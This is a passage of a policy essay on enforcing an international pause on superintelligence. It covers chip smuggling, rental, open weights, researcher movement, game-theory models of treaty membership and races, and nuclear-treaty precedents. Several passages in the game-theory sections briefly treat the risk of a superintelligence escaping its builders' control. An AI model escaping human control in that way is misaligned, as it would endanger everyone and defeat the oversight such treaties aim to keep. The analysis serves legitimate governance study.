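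Deals with individual countries replaced the old rule. Under a preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, the United Arab Emirates might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300) every year. About 100,000 of them would go to G42's own systems. That is roughly five times the computing power the old rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. A new government can drop a limit that the previous one set alone, which is an argument for putting chip controls into a treaty.

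Smuggling is harder to measure, but official cases give some idea of its scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At the price used earlier, that is about 5,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in two months. Such cases include only the networks that are caught. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, more than a hundred times as many as in this case.

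Controls on chip exports to one region tend to push smuggling into another. In 2023 the United States restricted exports to Central Asia and the Middle East, partly because chips were going on to China. Smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia, where Malaysia and Thailand became hotspots, and the Carnegie Endowment expected new controls there to move it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. A pause treaty that some countries hadn't joined would probably have the same problem, with chips going to non-members for use there as well as for shipment elsewhere.

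Most of this smuggling, however, has served China, a huge market with many buyers, and China would be a founding party to most of the proposed treaties. A smaller country outside the treaty couldn't easily attract that much smuggling, but it might not need to. One hundredth of the estimated flow into China is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 14 months.

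Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Parties would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and normally refuse sales to non-parties. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. This would be much stricter than export licensing, because inspectors could spot a missing chip from a gap in the register.

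A country that expected to stay out of the treaty would have a strong reason to stock up on chips before tracking began. The Diffusion Rule gave buyers about four months between its publication and the date they were due to comply, and treaty negotiations would probably last longer than that. Interim rules can shorten the time available. When China proposed new export controls on AI technology on 16 October 2026, it required exporters to register certain transfers from the same day, a month before public consultation closed, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

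### Renting chips in another country

A developer who rents chips over the internet can start within hours, without having to ship equipment or move staff. The consequences depend on where the chips are.

If the rented chips are in a country that is party to the treaty, inspectors can watch what the customer does. Scher and colleagues would therefore let non-parties go on renting monitored chips, although they mention a ban on rental, and even on access to the parties' AI models, as a possible further step. The more serious risk is a company from a party that rents chips in a non-party, where inspectors have no right of entry. MIRI also worries that a party's government might secretly move forbidden research to a country that nobody monitors. Article VIII of its draft makes each state responsible for its own part of such an arrangement, for instance if a company in one country hired somebody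 in a second to operate chips in a third.

There is little public evidence on cross-border rental, but under the Gulf plans American companies would control most of the chips. The Emirates might receive 500,000 chips a year, of which about 400,000 would go to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for use in their data centres there. Chavez expects the export licences to require logs, audits and American inspection rights. The American government could then see how those companies used the chips even if the Emirates never joined the treaty.

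The United States would have less control over the other data centres in the Gulf. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 includes checks on customers, but it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs. Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement as of October 2025, and Humain is expected to own and operate its Nvidia data centres on its own. The expected licences would also ban Chinese technology and personnel, and China would be unlikely to accept a pause in which only Americans could inspect the Gulf's largest clusters.

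China would also have to tighten its rules. Its draft export controls do not cover access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and they would simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. These rules are reasonable for a country that wants to sell AI services, but under a pause, a Chinese company's computing centre in a country outside the treaty would be an obvious place to continue forbidden work.

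### Published methods

A published training method is available in every country on the same day, and nobody can withdraw it. Occasionally a single idea is worth years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of progress.

Much of what a non-party could use to develop AI is already public, and the treaty can only affect what comes next. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also cover publishing and teaching. If it worked, non-parties would have to do more of the research themselves, whereas Plan A's rule on publishing advances would continue to give them access to new findings.

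American law has restricted dangerous knowledge before, with mixed results. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* to stop it from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The government also classed cryptography as a munition until 1996 to limit its spread. AI looks more like cryptography than like nuclear weapons, because private companies and universities in many countries already have the knowledge.

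The ban would therefore slow this form of leakage but not stop it. A non-party that continued its own research might eventually cancel out the parties' hardware advantage, but MIRI expects this would take many years for a state with little compute.

### Downloadable model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Many developers publish their models' weights. A country outside the treaty can download these open-weight models in hours and avoid most of the expense of catching up.

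How far behind it would still be depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models had similar lags when they came out, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, with no clear trend.

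Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't prepare their models for questions they haven't seen. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

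A lag measured in days would stop being useful once a pause began. When Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, Raschka counted a lag of 64 days. A month later the count was 93, although the model hadn't changed. If the leading developers paused, the count would keep rising by one each day, but the gap in ability (337 points for Kimi against 368 for the leading closed model) would stay the same until a developer outside the treaty closed it.

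No treaty can recall model weights that are already public, and these do not count as leakage either. Scher and colleagues accept this, since between 50 and 100 models already exceeded their limit of 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and many of them could be downloaded. Their proposal would instead forbid anyone to put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an old model. A hundred H100s could do that much in 29 days. The limit would not legally bind a country outside the treaty, which could keep improving the best model it had downloaded.

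A treaty can still prevent the release of more model weights. Companies that could no longer train new models might publish their existing ones or sell them abroad. Neither leading country currently seems eager to stop this. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

China's draft export controls come closer, but they have a large exemption. They cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to transfer the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions. 荣智慧 lists these as at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The last condition is sensible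 because many frontier models now use less than 10^26 FLOP. The controls would apply when a company transferred ownership of the technology, licensed it abroad, came under foreign control or installed an unpublished model on machines overseas.

China's draft controls exempt anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. They would hardly affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, because its weights are available to everyone. A pause treaty modelled on the draft could do much to restrict corporate moves like that of Manus, but little to restrict downloads. China may go further, since officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

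### Researchers, and Ball's objection

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's general AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. Such people can move to another country within weeks, and they have unpublished knowledge, including which expensive experiments failed.

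How much leading researchers can contribute depends on how much compute they have. In the model of research progress from the previous section, a tenfold increase in research labour speeds up progress 3.5-fold if compute stays the same. The model treats all researchers alike, so it probably understates what a few dozen leading ones would add to an inexperienced team. But with only 16 chips, even they couldn't do much frontier research.

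A pause would put thousands of AI specialists on the job market at once, and a wealthy country outside the treaty could offer them jobs. States have competed for scientists before. At the end of the Second World War, American and British teams searched Germany for its nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union, and the United States hired German rocket engineers.

In an objection that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Dean Ball asks whether a deal between the United States and China would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip factories, data centres or laboratories elsewhere. He also asks whether Washington would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and semiconductor engineers to keep them from leaving. He points out that both measures are common in autocracies.

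China already does something similar without a treaty. Leading researchers at private AI companies have had to hand over their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, says the motive is to protect trade secrets. Since July 2026, new Chinese rules on foreign investment have also restricted companies' ability to send technical staff abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* advises Australia and its partners to keep their researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose instead of copying these controls. A two-country pause would therefore begin with American researchers free to leave and Chinese researchers unable to.

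To keep AI development from moving abroad, MIRI mainly proposes regulating the work while leaving people free to travel. Its draft treaty would forbid parties to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip prohibited research anywhere, and would require them to hold their citizens and companies to the same "do-not-assist" rule. If the United States joined and the United Arab Emirates did not, an American could still move to Abu Dhabi but would risk arrest for working there on a forbidden training method. Investors could buy Emirati bonds, but not shares in a laboratory doing such work.

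Democracies already have laws of this kind. Under American export law, telling a foreigner about a controlled technology counts as an export and requires a licence, even inside the United States. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have also needed a licence to help certain advanced chip factories in China. These laws restrict a few activities for a few people and don't require anyone to surrender a passport.

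MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research. There is a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers are more expensive, but there are not many of them. Paying all 5,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the big American companies are spending on compute. It would also make them more expensive for countries outside the treaty to hire, though it wouldn't retain anyone who cared more about building superintelligence than about money.

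This answers the narrow form of Ball's objection. A treaty doesn't need general capital controls or mass confiscation of passports, because targeted bans on investment and assistance can achieve much of the same effect. But these bans have gaps. Many researchers in American laboratories are citizens of other countries, and one who moved back permanently to a country outside the treaty would have little to fear from an American court. Advice given by video call is also much easier to hide than a data centre.

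The broader objection still holds. To enforce the duty, governments would have to know what several thousand people were working on, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of former researchers, placing auditors in some organisations, and having American and Chinese officials interview researchers. The ban on teaching and publishing would also restrict speech, which taking away a passport does not. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance, that narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse, and that without a treaty as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence. The last point is a reason to accept the controls for those who share their view of the danger, but it doesn't make the controls less intrusive.

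Ball's final suggestion, a global agreement, would reduce the problem without removing it. Each country that joins leaves one fewer where researchers can legally continue their work, but its government must then enforce the research ban at home.

### What could help a non-party within a year

The following ranking is a judgement, and it assumes a non-party with money, electricity and some data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates.

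| Rank | Channel | Help within a year | Time to take effect | Share caused by the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips | Decides whether a large forbidden run is possible | Weeks, or months if there is no building | Moderate: early stockpiling and smuggling |
| 2 | Model weights | A starting point roughly three to ten months behind the frontier | Hours | Small, unless companies release more |
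| 3 | Researchers | Could take a project with enough chips beyond imitation | Weeks to months | Large |
| 4 | Remote rental | Large in unmonitored data centres, small in monitored ones | Hours to days | Large |
| 5 | Published methods | Perhaps a threefold saving in compute, if research elsewhere continues | Immediate | Small or negative |
| 6 | Investment | Little until a data centre opens | Four months to more than a year | Large, but rich states don't need it |

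Chips rank first because almost everything else depends on them. Model weights are nearly as useful, but every country can have them, so they give a country outside the treaty no advantage over its rivals. The third and fourth channels could easily switch places. If American companies had hundreds of thousands of chips in a country outside the treaty and the US government failed to monitor them, chip rental would matter more than a few dozen new researchers.

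The first two channels depend heavily on what happens before the treaty takes effect, while buyers can still stock up and developers can still publish. The treaty has more influence over researchers and rental, because most of those involved would be citizens or companies of member countries.

A country with hardly any data centres would have no chips to rent out, and new ones would arrive too slowly to matter much within a year. But unless its government enforced the do-not-assist duty, researchers there could still download the best open-weight models and remotely operate machines in another country outside the treaty.

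## Why one non-member can matter more than its size: the game theory

If a country that produces 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases stays out of a climate treaty, the treaty can still deal with the other 99 per cent, and the harm depends on total emissions. Superintelligence would be different if the people who fear it are right, because a system built in one country could harm everyone, even if no other country built one.

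Economists classify public goods, which people benefit from whether or not they helped provide them, by how individual contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules. For a summation good, such as cuts in emissions, the contributions add up. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as in the search for a vaccine.

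Restraint in developing superintelligence is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the least restrained developer. A government that expects superintelligence to be safe and beneficial would instead see building it as a best-shot good, since one success would serve everyone. On either view, a single developer could be enough to determine the outcome for every country.

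### Why most countries stay out of a summation treaty

No world government can make countries join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to stay. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) calculated how many would. In the simplest form of the model, a country that acts, for instance by cutting emissions, loses *c*, and every country, including itself, gains *b*. Because *b* is less than *c*, no country would act alone. Treaty members decide together, though, and if all *k* of them act, each gains *kb*. Acting is worthwhile for them once *kb* is at least *c*, and the smallest *k* that meets this condition is the size of the stable coalition.

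Take 20 countries, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5:

| Countries that act | Each member gets | Each non-member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 17.5 | – |

Three countries join and 17 free-ride. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fourth country would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 by staying out. The 20 countries together gain 52.5, only 15 per cent of the 350 they would gain if all of them acted.

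Every country would prefer to be one of the 17 that stay out. If they decided one after another, the first 17 would refuse to join, and the last three would join out of self-interest.

Larger coalitions form only when countries have little to gain from cooperating. If acting costs 18.5 instead of 2.5, the stable coalition has 19 members, but even full cooperation would leave each country only 1.5 better off. Barrett concludes that treaties attract the fewest members when the world needs cooperation most, although trade penalties against non-members can enlarge a coalition.

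The incentives are different for a weakest-link good. Suppose the same 20 countries face the same cost of 2.5, but each gains 20 if all of them take part and nothing if any stays out. Once 19 have joined, the last gets 17.5 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to free-ride. But a country that expects another to refuse would lose 2.5 by joining, so it will refuse too. The two stable outcomes are that everyone joins or that nobody does.

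Hirshleifer therefore expected people to come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of a summation good. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). But in later experiments, reported in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), weakest-link groups did especially badly when players did not know how much they had to contribute to reach a threshold, because nobody could make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges helped. Governments in a pause treaty would be similarly uncertain about the scale at which training becomes dangerous, though they may not behave like players in an experiment.

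### The risk from capable and weak outsiders

A pure weakest-link model exaggerates Vanuatu's importance, because a country that couldn't build superintelligence doesn't endanger the pause by refusing to promise not to build it. A better model gives each non-member its own level of risk.

Let *hᵢ* be the yearly chance that outsider *i* builds a dangerous system. If this chance stays the same, the probability that the outsider has not built one after *T* years is exp(−*T* · *hᵢ*), where exp is the exponential function. If the outsiders act independently, multiplying their probabilities together gives the chance that none of them has built one. The risk is whatever remains:

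risk over *T* years = 1 − exp(−*T* · Σ*hᵢ*)

Here Σ*hᵢ* is the sum of the outsiders' yearly chances. The numbers in the table are invented, since nobody has measured these chances.

| Outsiders | Sum of yearly chances | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One capable country at 5% | 5% | 39% |
| A hundred weak countries at 0.001% each | 0.1% | 1% |
| All 101 countries | 5.1% | 40% |

If all hundred weak countries joined and kept their promises, the ten-year risk would fall from 40 to 39 per cent. If the capable country joined instead, it would fall to 1 per cent. With these numbers, the capable country matters as much as 5,000 weak ones.

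The members can reduce the risk from the capable country even if it doesn't sign. If they halved its yearly chance of success by denying it chips, that risk would drop from 39 to 22 per cent. On this model, Dean Ball is right that Vanuatu can stay out, and the members should focus nearly all their effort on the few outsiders that could succeed.

However, the model omits several things, some of which make weak countries more important. For example, outsiders can help one another. A weak country's own chance over ten years is only 0.01 per cent. But if it hosted researchers who remotely ran experiments in the capable country, raising that country's yearly chance from 5 to 6 per cent, the ten-year risk would rise from 39 to 45 per cent.

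The yearly chances may also grow as training gets cheaper, although chips wearing out without replacement would tend to lower them. If the chance for each of the hundred weak countries doubled every year, their combined risk would be only 3 per cent over the first five years but 64 per cent over ten. An exemption for weak countries might therefore be sensible at first but become reckless later.

Members can also cheat. If two members each had a 1 per cent chance per year of completing a secret project, the risk that at least one would do so within ten years would be 18 per cent, far more than the risk from the hundred weak outsiders. Barrett's model doesn't cover secret cheating, because it assumes that everyone can see who is cooperating.

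Finally, the chances are not independent. MIRI warns that if one state raced to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the treaty and race too. A single capable outsider could therefore raise the risk from every country that has enough chips. MIRI also points out that members have to pay to monitor even harmless outsiders. This cost is highest at the beginning, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the work.

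### How beliefs change the game

The weakest-link example assumed that every government wants the pause to succeed. Game theorists call that situation an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. But a government might instead want the others to pause so that it can win. This can make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

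Which game governments are playing depends on what they believe. Suppose that a government considers breaking a joint pause to build superintelligence alone. It expects disaster with probability *p*, at a loss of *D*, and otherwise a victory worth *W*. If continuing the pause is worth zero, breaking it pays only when

*p* < *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives this threshold. It is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent if disaster is 99 times as bad. Governments that think the danger is above the threshold are in an assurance game. The threshold doesn't depend on how much they would hate to lose the race, because it applies when the rival is pausing. One reader objected that leaders may value victory far more than these ratios suggest, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from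 dying of old age.

A country's best choice can change if it expects its rival to race. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Neither can pause, and one of them always develops AGI in the end. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A careful country has a chance *x* of beating an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

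With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the dividing line is at *c* = 2. The next table shows one country's expected payoff on either side of it.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Careful | 7 | 3 |
| Careful | Accelerate | 3 | −1 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 1 |

When the harm from a catastrophe is low, accelerating is always better. When it is high, a country that expects its rival to be careful gets 6 by being careful too and only 3 by accelerating. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too (1 instead of −1). Fear of catastrophe therefore makes a treaty possible, but the parties must also be able to reassure each other that they will be careful.

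*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of catastrophe alone might not stop an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a government that waits survives because the threat of retaliation deters its enemy. Waiting in an AI race doesn't make a government safer, because it would suffer just as much if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

Countries that are behind in AI may be the least willing to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can lead the other, and assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. For a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that two equal states would keep to a joint pause if both saw losing control as at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.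 If both put that ratio above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state leads by enough to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, the one behind would keep to a joint pause only if it put the ratio above about 3.6. This is a worry for a pause between the United States and China, because every country outside it would start from behind.

A trailing country also has to believe it can win. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of doom and winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, defecting is worthwhile only for a player with a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. Few outsiders could be that confident while the United States and China could restart their projects. An outsider might be more confident if it thought the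 two were unable or unwilling to respond.

The hope of dominance and the fear of extinction are also connected. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence able to overpower every military would, for the same reason, be catastrophic if it escaped control. Rivals might also attack the data centres before it was finished. On this argument, a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance should also take its dangers seriously, which would make the race an assurance game. But a government could expect dominance and still trust its own engineers to control the system.

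Public statements are mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, based mainly on polls, expert statements and new safety institutes. Advocates of a pause already talk like players in an assurance game. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes several who ask for a pause that other major powers join, and finds almost nobody who wants one country to stop alone.

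### Why more independent developers raise the risk

The more governments there are that could build superintelligence, the more likely it is that at least one will think the gamble worthwhile, even if all of them want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of 20 nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement, which tends to be more optimistic when more governments are deciding.

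If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful project beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the project is harmful enough that each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with 20.

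These figures assume that the actors err independently. Governments that read the same research would probably make many of the same mistakes, so going from four actors to 20 would add less risk than the formula implies. The actors also don't have to be states. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb before the magazine *The Progressive* published it, and all four had kept it.

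A government that understood the problem could correct for it by asking why the others had held back. In another of the paper's examples, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the project looks beneficial, but each of four actors should do so only if it estimates a benefit at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something good. For example, a single country could block a treaty that every country had to ratify.

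Competition adds a separate danger, because rivals who fear losing take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*, and "enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

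In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster likelier if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so they settle on *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore

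1 − *μ* ÷ (*en*)

With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. With half the enmity, two teams take no risks, and the risk for five is 60 per cent. Information can increase the risk, to 67 per cent for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities.

Extra teams can reduce the danger in the exceptional case where skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With half the enmity and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

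Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but based on this earlier work they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. The race model gives more reason for optimism about a pause that leaves just one developer outside, because a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry and would choose full safety. So if haste is the main problem, the members gain a lot by leaving the race even when one country stays in it. But the model assumes that enough care removes all danger. MIRI thinks that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, however slowly they go, and if MIRI is right, the last outsider is still a threat.

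### What a leaky pause can buy

People who would accept incomplete membership argue that a pause can be useful even if it eventually fails. Suppose, in the outsider-risk formula, that the world has a 20 per cent yearly chance of building a dangerous system without a treaty, and that a leaky pause leaves only the 5 per cent chance that one capable outsider builds it. Both figures are again invented. The ten-year risk falls from 86 to 39 per cent, and the risk takes almost 14 years to reach 50 per cent instead of about three and a half. Researchers could use the extra years to work on controlling AI, and diplomats could use them to bring in more countries.

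The counterargument, which MIRI acknowledges, is that a leaky pause stops the most careful developers while the reckless ones continue. If the same yearly chances apply to building any superintelligence, safe or not, the leaky pause cuts the chance of one being built within ten years from 86 to 39 per cent, a factor of about 2.2. The pause therefore reduces the ten-year risk of disaster unless the outsider's system would be more than about 2.2 times as likely to end in disaster as one built without the treaty.

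Someone who thinks any superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly be fatal should therefore welcome even a leaky pause, since the outsider could hardly do worse. But if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when the leading companies build it and 50 per cent when a careless outsider does, a leaky pause is a mistake unless the extra time would make the outsider's system much safer or allow the members to stop it.

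The benefit also runs out if the capable outsider never joins. An annual risk of 5 per cent compounds to 92 per cent over 50 years. If that country joined after ten years and complied, and the hundred weak countries stayed outside at their original odds, the 50-year risk would be 42 per cent, nearly all of it from the first decade.

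## What nuclear treaties show about membership

The outsider-risk formula relies on guesses, but arms control has a long record of treaties that some countries stayed outside. Sometimes only the few powers that hold a weapon agree to cap or cut it. But nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and most members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Treaties between the main powers

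The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered five navies. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also capped the size of ships and guns. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full model treaty from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Washington treaty also named the ships to be scrapped.

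Countries outside the naval treaty posed little threat to it. Germany, the most likely sixth naval power, was already bound by the much tighter limits of the Treaty of Versailles, and battleships took years to build in plain view. The problems came from the treaty's members, who competed in building cruisers because the treaty did not cap their number. Finke notes that several members broke the treaty in spirit or outright. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

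The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Britain, France and China had a few hundred warheads each, far too few to upset the balance between two arsenals of that size, so the treaty could work without them.

START soon needed three more members. Within five months of the signing, the Soviet Union broke up and left some of its long-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three joined START, sent the warheads to Russia and entered the NPT as non-nuclear states. The weapons on their territory had made them essential to the treaty, and a country that acquired enough AI chips could become essential to a pause in the same way.

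Non-member countries and groups did more damage to other two-power treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty made it harder to protect Americans from attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of them parties to it. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The United States left it in 2019, mainly over Russian violations, but American officials also complained that China, a non-party, could build as many as it liked.

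Two powers can ignore outsiders as long as the outsiders are far behind and the two care mostly about the balance between themselves. The United States and China have that kind of lead in AI, but a balance between them would not protect anyone from a superintelligence built in a third country.

### The NPT bargain

A global treaty was harder to arrange. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. On their account, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other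 and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, reports in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that 191 states have joined. Finke counts 190, probably because of a dispute over whether North Korea is still a member.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

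Non-nuclear states give up the most under the NPT. They promise not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them. They must also sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was already ten years old when diplomats were finishing the treaty. Its inspectors check that no uranium or plutonium leaves a country's peaceful nuclear facilities for use in weapons. The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections.

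In return, the five promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states build them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Non-nuclear states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that can help them with equipment, materials and knowledge must do so, with particular attention to developing countries.

Security was another part of the bargain. *Nonproliferation's Contribution* (Perkovich and Choubey, 2010) explains that each new member gives its neighbours more reason to believe they can safely do without a bomb. Many non-nuclear states also had a superpower to protect them.

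The number of countries with nuclear weapons or advanced programmes fell from 21 in the 1960s to 16 in the 1980s and 10 by 2004, according to Brookings' *Introduction and Rationale*, the opening chapter of a book on arms control. The NPT was one of several causes. Taiwan and South Korea stopped their nuclear weapons work under secret American pressure, after Washington reaffirmed that it would protect them. Perkovich and Choubey think Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up theirs largely for domestic reasons.

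### The countries that stayed out or left

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Israel probably had them before the treaty opened for signature. India tested a device in 1974, and India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it, then left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

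The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived its first 22 years without France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, which did not join until 1992. This is some evidence that a treaty can start with important members missing. But neither country wanted to spread nuclear weapons freely, and the treaty would have let them keep their own, whereas a pause treaty would require a missing AI power to stop its own development work.

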